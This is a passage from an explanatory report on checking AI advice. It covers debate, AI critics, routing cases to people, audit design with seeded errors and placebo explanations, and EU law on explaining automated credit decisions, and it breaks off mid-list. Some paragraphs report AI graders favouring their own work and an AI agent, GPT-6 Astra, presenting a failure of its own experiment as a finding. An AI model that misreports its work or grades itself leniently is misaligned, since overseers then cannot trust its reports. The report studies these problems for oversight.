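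Reviewers' preferences are not much help in choosing a format. The one-sided argument was the format participants most often said helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer (83% of responses), although a different model had written it afterwards. They also accepted the most wrong answers with this format.

### Two models in a debate

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and respond to each other over several rounds, and a person decides which answer is right. Debate is meant to make false claims harder to defend, because an opponent can point out their weaknesses.

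Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, half with mainstream views and half sceptical. The judges gave an answer, followed a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o, which they could question, and then answered again. In other sessions, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for one answer, which had a 50% chance of being right. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions.

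Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They ran five experiments with 507 people in all. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser stayed about the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started out doing worse than guessing, and its final nine-point lead over the single-adviser group could be due to chance because each experiment had only about 100 people.

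Both trials put the single adviser at a disadvantage, because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Figures from Rahman and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. With a single adviser, judges reached the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong.

| Format | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 84% | 37% |
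| Debate | 70% | 70% |

The figures in the debate row rest on the assumption that judges do equally well whichever side the system favours. On these figures, debate nearly doubles the share of errors caught but lowers the share of good advice accepted by 14 percentage points. If the system is right more than about 70% of the time, people would make more correct decisions with the single adviser. If it is right 90% of the time, they would be right in about 79% of cases with the single adviser and 70% with debate. Debate therefore makes most sense where missing an error does far more harm than rejecting good advice.

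Debate is also slow. Sessions in the COVID-19 trial took about 11 minutes, nearly three times as long as Cigna's dashboards listed for a prior authorisation. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining several people's answers after a debate and giving more weight to confident answers. This takes more staff time. Letting the judges discuss the case afterwards brought no further improvement. Using weaker AI models as judges would be cheaper, but the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

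### A second model as critic

A critic uses the automatic step checking described earlier to list suspected faults in a recommendation, which the reviewer then checks.

Using several AI critics catches more errors than using one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Using several critics probably also adds false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

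*Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared usability checks on software and found false-alarm rates of 17 to 18% for two AI models and 0 to 14% for human inspectors. In *ACT as Human* (2025), models checking labelled data for mistakes wrongly flagged about 5 to 15% of all items. Using a different model produced only slightly fewer false alarms than having a model check its own work. On a set of about 50,000 pictures, GPT-4o raised 2,805 false alarms about its own labels, and the best alternative model raised 2,692.

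Suppose a bank has 1,000 recommendations to review, and 100 of them are wrong. A critic flags 70 of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones, so the officer gets 160 flags, 90 of them false. Checking the flagged files at ten minutes each takes about 27 hours, compared with 167 hours for checking all 1,000. The critic misses the other 30 errors, and an officer who trusts it will miss them too.

The officer also has to recognise when the critic is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of three AI agents that assessed teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. Counting the errors a critic finds does not show whether reviewers make better decisions with it than without it.

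### Judging first and forced pauses

Some remedies slow reviewers down without changing the advice. Reviewers may have to record their own decision before they see the advice, or wait before they can accept it. Buçinca and colleagues called such procedures "cognitive forcing functions" in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Mishra and colleagues summarise the result as less over-reliance but more effort.

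Later results are less encouraging. In the dermatology experiments described earlier, diagnosing before seeing the advice did not detectably change final accuracy. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions reduced over-reliance on language models but did not improve appropriate reliance. This can happen when people become more wary of all advice, good and bad.

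The COVID-19 trial also suggests that committing to an answer before hearing arguments is weak protection. Every judge did so, but judges who were right still gave in about half the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer. More might have given in without committing first, but the trial had no group that skipped this step.

The evidence on pauses has a similar gap. The used-car experiment made everyone look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, and participants still accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. The experiment had no group that could answer immediately, so its results don't show whether the wait helped.

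### Sending only some cases to people

All the remedies so far assume that a person looks at every case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, offer a method for choosing which cases people should see:

1. Adjust the AI's estimates so that they match reality. Of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true, for example, 70% should be true.
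2. Show people these estimates and record how often they decide correctly at each level.
3. Compare this with how often the AI would be right alone. At an estimate of either 70% or 30%, it would be right 70% of the time.
4. Let the AI decide wherever it does better, and send the other cases to people.

The researchers tried this on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, with estimates from GPT-4o and the option of searching the web. When GPT-4o estimated 50%, following it was no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. When it estimated 81%, it was right 81% of the time and people about 79%. The best rule was to send people the statements with estimates between 33% and 69%.

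The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the estimate they see. This let the researchers predict how well untested designs would work. They then tested five designs on about 2,000 new participants, and the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's estimate every time | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
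| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The last design did 2.6 points better than showing people every estimate, and it took less than half the time. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right cases, since showing people the estimates for those cases added almost nothing.

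Routing worked mainly by stopping people from overruling the AI when it was probably right. The participants were overconfident, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. In the earlier study, by contrast, the radiologists' main problem was giving the AI's evidence too little weight.

The drawback of this rule is that nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes. The AI decides alone on a statement it rates as 70% likely to be true, although it will be wrong about three times in ten. If the false income figure made a bank's system confident about refusing Lind, no officer would open her payslips. The method can be optimized for goals other than accuracy, so a bank could give wrongful refusals extra weight or send every refusal to a person.

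People also add less accuracy as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best design would still send a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

### Ranking the remedies

From the strongest evidence of a benefit to the weakest, the order is roughly this:

1. Sending only uncertain cases to people. About 3,500 people took part, and the researchers predicted the results in advance. The benefit is better accuracy and less work, and confident errors go unseen.
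2. Showing source passages instead of a model's explanation. People caught about twice as many errors for eight extra seconds per answer. This comes from one trial, but it fits the MIT Solve finding that people deferred less when they could check a claim.
3. Debate. Two trials with human judges found gains, but debate is slow and makes people reject more good advice.
4. Judging first and forced pauses. These reduced over-reliance in 2021, but later work has not shown a clear gain in accuracy.
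5. Arguments for and against. The evidence is one trial with 25 people per group, and the improvement could be chance.
6. Critics. They find many errors, but the studies here measure the critics' performance and not the decisions of reviewers who use them.
7. Splitting advice into parts. This comes last because the trial was a good one and people caught fewer errors.

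## How should an audit be designed and scored?

A bank that adopts one of these remedies still has to find out how many errors get past its own officers, which experiments with news articles or used cars can't measure. In a hypothetical case, Marta Lind's bank now produces 1,000 loan recommendations a week, each with a written explanation, and an officer accepts or overrides each recommendation. The table shows a typical week as an all-knowing observer would see it. "Right" means right by the bank's own lending rules, applied to the applicant's true circumstances.

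| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts | 920 | 20 | 940 |
| Officer overrides | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The system is wrong 5% of the time, and the officers catch 60% of its errors. But the bank records only the right-hand column, so the auditors have to estimate the rest.

### Which cases to grade

The auditors should draw cases at random from both accepted and overridden advice. If they graded only overridden advice, they would find half of it wrong but miss the 20 errors that officers accepted. Grading only accepted advice would miss the 30 sound recommendations that officers overrode. Complaints are an even worse guide, because an applicant like Lind, whose letter omits the income figure, may not know there is anything to complain about.

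Auditors don't have to sample overridden and accepted cases at the same rate. Suppose 60 of 1,000 cases were overridden, 30 of them with errors, and 940 were accepted, 20 of them with errors. A plain random sample of 300 would include only about 18 overridden cases, so the auditors might take all 60 and a random 240 of the accepted ones. On average, they would find 30 errors in the overridden cases and about 5 in the accepted ones. Dividing 35 by 300 gives an error rate of 12%, more than twice the true rate of 5%, because overridden cases are over-represented. To correct for this, the auditors count each sampled accepted case as 940 ÷ 240, or about 3.9 cases. The 5 errors then stand for about 20, which brings the total to 50 errors in 1,000 cases.

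The estimate of 20 is imprecise because it rests on five errors in the sample. That count is consistent with about 8 to 40 in the whole week, which would mean officers catch between 43% and 79% of errors.

Graders should first decide from the file alone what the bank ought to have done, then read the recommendation and check its reasons claim by claim, and learn only at the end what the officer did. A suggested mark probably pulled the Greek teachers' own marks towards it, and seeing a colleague's sign-off could sway a grader in the same way. For part of the sample, the auditors should also rerun the system with changed inputs to test whether the explanations are faithful.

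### How much a clean sample proves

Auditors who find no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases still can't rule out a true error rate of about 1% by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 sound cases in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. In a system that makes 1,000 recommendations a week, a 1% error rate would mean 10 wrong ones a week, or roughly 500 a year. When an audit finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 cases without an error, which is three weeks' entire output.

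The limit is much looser for small groups. If one applicant in 20 has two jobs, as Lind does, a random sample of 300 includes about 15 of them, and even if the auditor finds no errors among those 15, the true error rate could be as high as 18%. The software could misread the income of one in six such applicants and still pass the audit. An auditor who suspects such a problem should sample that group more heavily and adjust the overall figures as above.

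### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real recommendations to test whether reviewers find it. For example, an auditor takes a sound approval, changes the applicant's income in the advice from $3,000 to $2,000, and turns the recommendation into a refusal.

If the officers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50, or 0.069, so the 95% range is 60% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, roughly 46% to 74%. At a 5% error rate, the week would contain 50 real errors, and the officers would miss about 20 of them, or between 13 and 27 given the range. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many seeded errors.

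The estimate from seeded cases is slightly more precise than one from grading 300 real cases, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. Seeded cases need no such grading because the auditors already know the right answer. They can also test for very harmful faults that are too rare to turn up in a sample.

The share of planted errors that officers catch depends on which types the auditors plant. Say officers catch 90% of invalid steps but only 30% of false premises. If the auditors plant 25 errors of each type, officers would catch 60% of them. But if four in five of the system's real errors are false premises, officers would catch only 42% of the real errors. The auditors should therefore grade the random sample first, see what kinds of error the system makes, and plant errors in similar proportions.

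Planting all 50 errors in one week would nearly double the share of wrong advice, from 5% to 9.5%, and might make the officers more alert than usual. Planting five a week for ten weeks would raise it only to 5.5%. An officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the audit also has to report how often officers override sound advice (30 times in 950, or about 3%). The results are too imprecise to compare individual officers, because one who catches 6 planted errors out of 10 could have a true detection rate between 26% and 88%.

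### Planting errors in live work

If an officer misses a planted refusal, the bank could send it to a real applicant. The safest seeds are fictional applications and copies of closed files with the names changed, because nobody is waiting for a decision on them, but officers may learn to recognise them. Altering the advice on a live application is more realistic, but the bank must then hold the decision until someone with the list of seeds has restored the correct advice, and it needs a plan for when that person is absent.

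Nobody should plant a wrong dose in a real patient's record, because a nurse or pharmacist could act on it before the auditor steps in. Simulated patients in a separate copy of the record system avoid this risk, but clinicians will know they are being tested and may take more care than usual. Even harmless planted errors take up clinicians' time. Fifty errors at ten minutes each take more than eight hours, which in a busy clinic leaves less time for real patients.

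Reviewers should know in advance that the audit includes planted errors, but not where they are. Airport screeners, for example, know that software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and they learn right after each one that it was fake. Prompt feedback matters for explanations too, because people can pick up faulty reasoning from wrong explanations, as Spitzer and colleagues found in the experiment described earlier. Punishing individual reviewers for their results would probably spoil the measurement, because reviewers would start hunting for planted errors or overriding anything that looked unusual.

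### Scoring explanations by the errors they expose

Seeds and samples measure the whole process. To measure what the explanations contribute, an auditor can use balanced error verifiability, a score that Zhu and colleagues proposed in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (April 2026). A reader judges whether each answer is right, once from the answer alone and once with the explanation. The auditor sorts the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the reader judged it correctly without the explanation. For each group, the auditor calculates the share of answers that the reader judged correctly with the explanation. The score is the unweighted average of the four shares.

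| The answer is | Without the explanation, the reader | Share judged correctly with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts it | 0.40 |
| Wrong | Rejects it | 0.70 |
| Right | Rejects it | 0.80 |
| Right | Accepts it | 0.95 |

The score here is (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.95) ÷ 4, or about 0.71. The 0.40 means the explanation helped the reader find 40% of the errors they would otherwise have missed. The 0.70 means the reader still flagged 70% of the errors they had caught, but dismissed the other 30% because of the explanation.

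A reader who accepts everything gets 0 in both wrong-answer cells and 1 in both right-answer cells, which averages to 0.5 no matter how accurate the system is. A reader who ignores the explanation and repeats the earlier verdict also scores 0.5.

Equal weighting prevents a system's high accuracy from masking its readers' failures, but it can also give unhelpful explanations a good score. If the bank's typical week shows how officers perform without explanations, the four shares can be used to calculate how they would perform with them. They would catch 8 of the 20 errors they had missed but miss 9 of the 30 they had caught, so they would catch 29 errors instead of 30. They would also accept 898 sound recommendations instead of 920. The explanations score 0.71 even though officers do worse on both counts with them. An audit should therefore publish the four shares and the number of cases in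 each cell along with the average.

A second look can raise the score even without an explanation. An officer who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are random, would score 0.80 just by rereading the same cases.

### More accurate models, less visible errors

Zhu and colleagues scored seven models on five sets of mathematical and factual questions. The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores, mainly because readers were worse at judging their wrong answers. Training one small model, Tulu 3.1, raised its accuracy on school mathematics by as much as 56 percentage points but changed its verifiability little. During the stage that trains the model towards preferred answers, its explanations went from exposing 72% of otherwise missed errors to exposing 60%. The researchers suspect that this stage makes wrong answers sound more convincing.

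That is plausible, but part of the difference between models may come from which questions each one gets wrong. A strong model gets only the hardest questions wrong, and errors on hard questions are harder to spot however they are worded. Sorting answers by whether the reader could judge them unaided only partly corrects for this.

Changing the style of the explanations did not reliably help. Numbering the steps, simplifying the language or making it more formal lowered the score for every model tested on school mathematics. Rewriting the least confident answers to sound unsure made little difference, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were right.

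Two methods worked, and both added information:

- For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with several other attempts at the same problem and marked where they disagreed. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08.
- For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and wrote its objections into the text. This raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

The bank could do something similar for Lind. A program could compare the paragraph with her file and add a note beside the $2,000 income figure saying that a payslip from another employer shows a further $1,000.

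The readers in these tests were three small language models. Nineteen students also judged 40 mathematical answers. They judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation, so the explanations did not help them.

### Predicting the model

Simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader predict what the model will do. It can be high even when error verifiability is low. If Lind's officer reads that her short time at her address added 18 points, the officer can predict that a longer stay would lower her score, but this doesn't help the officer notice that the income figure is wrong. The measure is more useful to a developer who wants to understand the model, or an applicant wondering what to change, than to an officer deciding whether to sign.

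Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. A language model turned the SHAP scores for each forecast into a short text, which mostly repeated what the scores already showed. The researchers then changed the three most influential inputs and asked judges whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. Judges were right 53% of the time with the scores alone and 58% with both the scores and the text, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

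### Placebo explanations

Audits need to give some people an empty explanation, just as drug trials give some patients a dummy pill because taking any pill can make people feel better. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people often let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier when the stranger gave the empty reason of having to make copies.

In their placebo test, Lukassen and colleagues asked judges to choose which of four ranges each electricity forecast's error fell into. Some judges saw no text, some saw the explanation for that forecast, and some saw an explanation written for a different week.

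| What came with the forecast | Judged correctly | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The real explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Another week's explanation | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not detectably differ. The researchers conclude that showing people text raised their confidence, regardless of its content. The results support this conclusion but don't establish it, because the increases were small, the increase for placebo texts fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the test could have missed a modest difference between real and placebo texts.

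When the forecasting model received false data, such as unusually low recent consumption in winter, judges recognised 30% of its forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one. The explanations faithfully described how the model had used the false data, which seems to have made the forecasts look sensible. A test on ordinary inputs alone would have missed this problem, because judges were right at least 95% of the time on those inputs with or without an explanation. An auditor should therefore test explanations on corrupted inputs too.

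All 2,730 judgements in the study came from two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. The study is therefore more useful for designing a control than for understanding how loan officers behave.

The bank would also need a different placebo, because an officer who read another applicant's explanation would notice the wrong figures at once. A paragraph that fits every refusal would work better, such as "This recommendation reflects a full assessment of the applicant's finances under the bank's lending criteria." The auditors would randomly give officers the bare recommendation, this paragraph or the real explanation. If officers catch no more errors with the real explanation than with the placebo, the explanation's content isn't helping them. Each group would have to judge about 390 seeded errors for the auditors to have an 80% chance of detecting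 a rise from 50% to 60% in the share caught. The need for so many cases is a strong reason to use archived files.

### Do the graders agree?

Everything so far depends on graders knowing which recommendations are wrong. At least two people should grade the same cases independently, and the audit should report how much their agreement exceeds chance.

Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare. If two graders each mark 15 of the 300 sampled recommendations as wrong, but only 3 of them are the same, they still agree on 276 cases, or 92%. Two people who each marked 5% of cases at random would agree 90.5% of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

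kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These graders barely agree on what an error is. The auditors could send the 24 disputed cases to a third grader. If nobody can resolve them, the auditors can only report that the sample's error rate is between 1% and 9%.

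According to Justified Posteriors, human graders in OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional tasks, agreed on which of two pieces of work was better only about 70% of the time. A bank auditing loan recommendations should expect higher agreement, at least on whether its own rules allow a loan, because income limits leave less room for dispute than judgments of quality.

### Language models as graders

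Auditors will want language models to do some of the grading. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that an automated grader on GDPval agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. That is fairly close, but RAND, a US research organisation, warns that model judges can be biased and unstable, and can disagree with experts in specialised fields.

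A model's grades can depend heavily on whether it reasons in writing first. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, models that judged bare answers immediately agreed with the students at a kappa of 0.07. When the models could reason in writing before judging, kappa rose to 0.48.

Models also favour their own work. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues on 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work, models preferred their own output to better human work. A bank that uses the same model to write and audit explanations should expect inflated scores.

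Auditing with a different developer's model helps only if the bias is towards the model's own text and not towards machine-written text in general. Futurism's *New Research Finds That ChatGPT Secretly Has a Deep Anti-Human Bias* describes an experiment in which older models strongly preferred AI-written descriptions of products, papers and films to human-written ones. Thirteen human assistants given the same choices preferred the AI-written versions only slightly.

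A Carnegie Mellon experiment reported by Inc. Russia shows how hard it can be to rule out a model's bias toward its own work. GPT-6 Astra graded 135 papers by nine AI systems, including itself. It judged 11 of its own 15 papers free of scientific integrity breaches, compared with only 10 of the other 120. It may have done the best work, but its own grades can't establish that. Scientists who checked its verdicts agreed with it on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

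AI reviewers can also be too lenient. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that AI agents reviewing their own papers mostly gave them a "weak reject" where human experts rejected the work outright. When several review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

A model can also miss an error because it never looks at the evidence. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of a faked 3D design that a judge could detect only by opening the project file and inspecting the shapes. In a study of 936 AI research agents, running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers missed when they read only the text, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. The bank's model judge therefore needs Lind's payslips as well as the paragraph about her.

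People should grade a random part of the same cases, which lets the auditors measure the judge's mistakes and correct for them. Say the comparison shows that the judge flags 70% of wrong recommendations and 5% of sound ones. In a typical week it would flag 35 of the 50 wrong ones and about 48 of the 950 sound ones, which looks like an error rate of 8.3%. The correction is:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

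This gives (0.083 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05), or about 5%. The calculation corrects the overall rate but can't show which of the 83 flags are false. It also becomes unreliable when the bank changes either model, because the 70% and 5% may no longer hold.

### What the audit report should disclose

A reader of the bank's audit needs enough detail to redo the calculations and to see what the auditors could have missed. The report should state:

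- the versions of the models, the instructions the bank gave them, the score cut-off and the dates
- the standard for a right recommendation, and who set it
- how the auditors chose the cases, and which ones they left out and why
- the number of right and wrong recommendations that officers accepted and overrode, with the uncertainty in each estimate
- the number and types of seeded errors, how often they appeared and what the officers knew about them
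- who or what graded the cases, what the graders could see and how well they agreed
- who paid for the audit and what access the auditors had

Epoch AI's assessment of whether models could do its staff's jobs is a useful example, although it tested general models and not a system that makes decisions about people. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders held the models to the same standards as employees. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

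The summary also describes individual failures, which are more informative than the average. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader who read only the write-up might not have noticed that this conclusion rested on a false premise.

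Hong and colleagues also disclose that they removed a simple chart-making task because one model could usually do it acceptably. Removing it lowers the average score, so readers need to know about it to interpret the results. Their figures also show why an audit should report model versions and dates. The leading models in October scored 65%, and by mid-November a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 82% in Epoch's tests, though it did not fully meet the standard on any task.

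Errors in lending or medical advice affect real people, so an audit of such advice should also lead to corrections. Lind's bank would find about five wrong decisions to correct among the 240 accepted cases it graded. The estimate implies about 15 more among the 700 accepted cases that nobody graded. The bank can find some of those by searching every file for the faults found in the sample, such as an income figure that covers only one of an applicant's two jobs.

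## What explanation can an affected person demand by law?

An audit that samples a few hundred files misses most wrong refusals, so applicants like Marta Lind may have to find the mistakes themselves. The law may require the bank to tell her that it recorded her income as $2,000, depending on where she lives and how much of the decision the bank left to software. The European rules are the most detailed, so we first assume that her bank is in the Netherlands.

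### Decisions left to software

Two articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply together. One of them, Article 22, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Although the article describes a right, the Dutch legal scholar Metikoš (2023) reads it as a prohibition, which means an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

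Three exceptions allow an organisation to leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law permits it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets anyone subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Metikoš cites a well-known paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi which argued that the GDPR contains no such right. The word "explanation" does appear in the preamble in this context, but the preamble is not binding.

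### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

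The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it.

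The Court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". Lind's bank refuses everyone who scores above 60, so its score would almost certainly qualify. A lender that considers a score alongside an interview and a year of bank statements might fall outside the rule. The ruling also affects whom Lind should ask for an explanation. Her bank runs the scoring model itself, so the bank must give her the explanation. If the software firm calculated the scores itself and sold them, as SCHUFA does, she could ask the firm.

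### What the explanation must contain

In February 2025, the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. Another court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the CJEU what the agency needed to do in practice.

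According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, but did not make this compulsory in every case.

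A bare formula is not enough, because the GDPR requires information to be concise and easy to understand. Suppose Lind's bank sent her "score = 39 + 18*a* + 13*b* + *c*, refuse if above 60". This fully and accurately describes how the points add up, but she could not tell from it that *b* stands for low income or that the bank had set it to 1 because a payslip was missing. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) notes that a description of every step the algorithm takes would not be enough by itself either.

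The words "actually applied" support Babic and Cohen's view, against Hadfield's, that a lender must give the reasons that led to a refusal. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards could be clear, polite and plausible but still unlawful if it does not describe how the bank used Lind's data.

Trade secrets can limit the explanation, but the organisation cannot decide this alone. If it thinks the information contains a trade secret or another person's data, it must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. Lind's bank therefore could not refuse an explanation simply by writing that its supplier keeps the model confidential. The bank would do well to obtain the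 necessary information when it buys the model, since it may otherwise have nothing to hand over.

Article 22 seems unchanged since the Court gave these rulings. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act and laws on aviation and machinery in July 2026, but not the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Euronews (2025) reported that many members of the European Parliament opposed changing the GDPR. The proposal was still under negotiation in April 2026.

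### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions have a weakness. If a loan officer seriously considers Lind's file and then follows the score, software alone has not made the decision, and Lind may lose the right to an explanation of the logic behind the score. A bank could add a reviewer just to avoid giving that explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The request goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not the developer.

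The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. The list includes systems for hiring, education, public benefits and assessing creditworthiness. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so fully automated refusals still fall mainly under the GDPR.

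| | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those made by software alone, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | Those based on a listed system's output, even if a person decides |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The organisation using the system |
| What it must explain | Which personal data it used and how | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
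| Right to a human review | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | No |

Lind's simple points table might not count as an AI system, because the Act is not meant to cover rules defined entirely by people. The machine-learning model that might replace it would count. The GDPR does not make this distinction.

### When Article 86 applies

The law firm COBALT describes the 2026 amendment as postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and a reader could take these requirements to include Article 86. But *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates.

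The amended Article 113 supports Steptoe. It makes the Act apply from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems and most of the duties of developers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which none of the exceptions mentions, so on the plain text it has applied since 2 August 2026.

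A bank could still try to resist a request today by arguing that no system is legally "high-risk" yet, because the rule that gives Annex III systems this status has been postponed. Lind could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have named Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it.

Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system is already in use before Chapter III takes effect on 2 December 2027, "this Regulation" applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Operators include deployers, so on a literal reading Article 86 would not cover the bank's existing model until such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank's model has no such deadline.

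The amendment's preamble gives good reason to doubt the literal reading. It explains this grace period in terms of selling systems and putting them into service without further certification, which has little to do with whether a bank explains a refusal. But the words "this Regulation" are broad. Until a court settles the point, people refused a loan by an existing system can't count on Article 86, even though it is formally in force.

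Article 15 also gives Lind a simpler option, which is to ask for the personal data that an organisation holds about her, whether or not software made the decision. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), considers that the right of access also covers scores derived from her data. An ordinary access request should therefore show her the $2,000 figure and the score of 71, though not necessarily how one led to the other.

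### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026 the AP published a 31-page draft on how to explain automated decisions under the GDPR. It distinguishes a general explanation, which the organisation gives everyone in advance, from a specific one, which it gives on request. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) lists what the specific explanation should contain:

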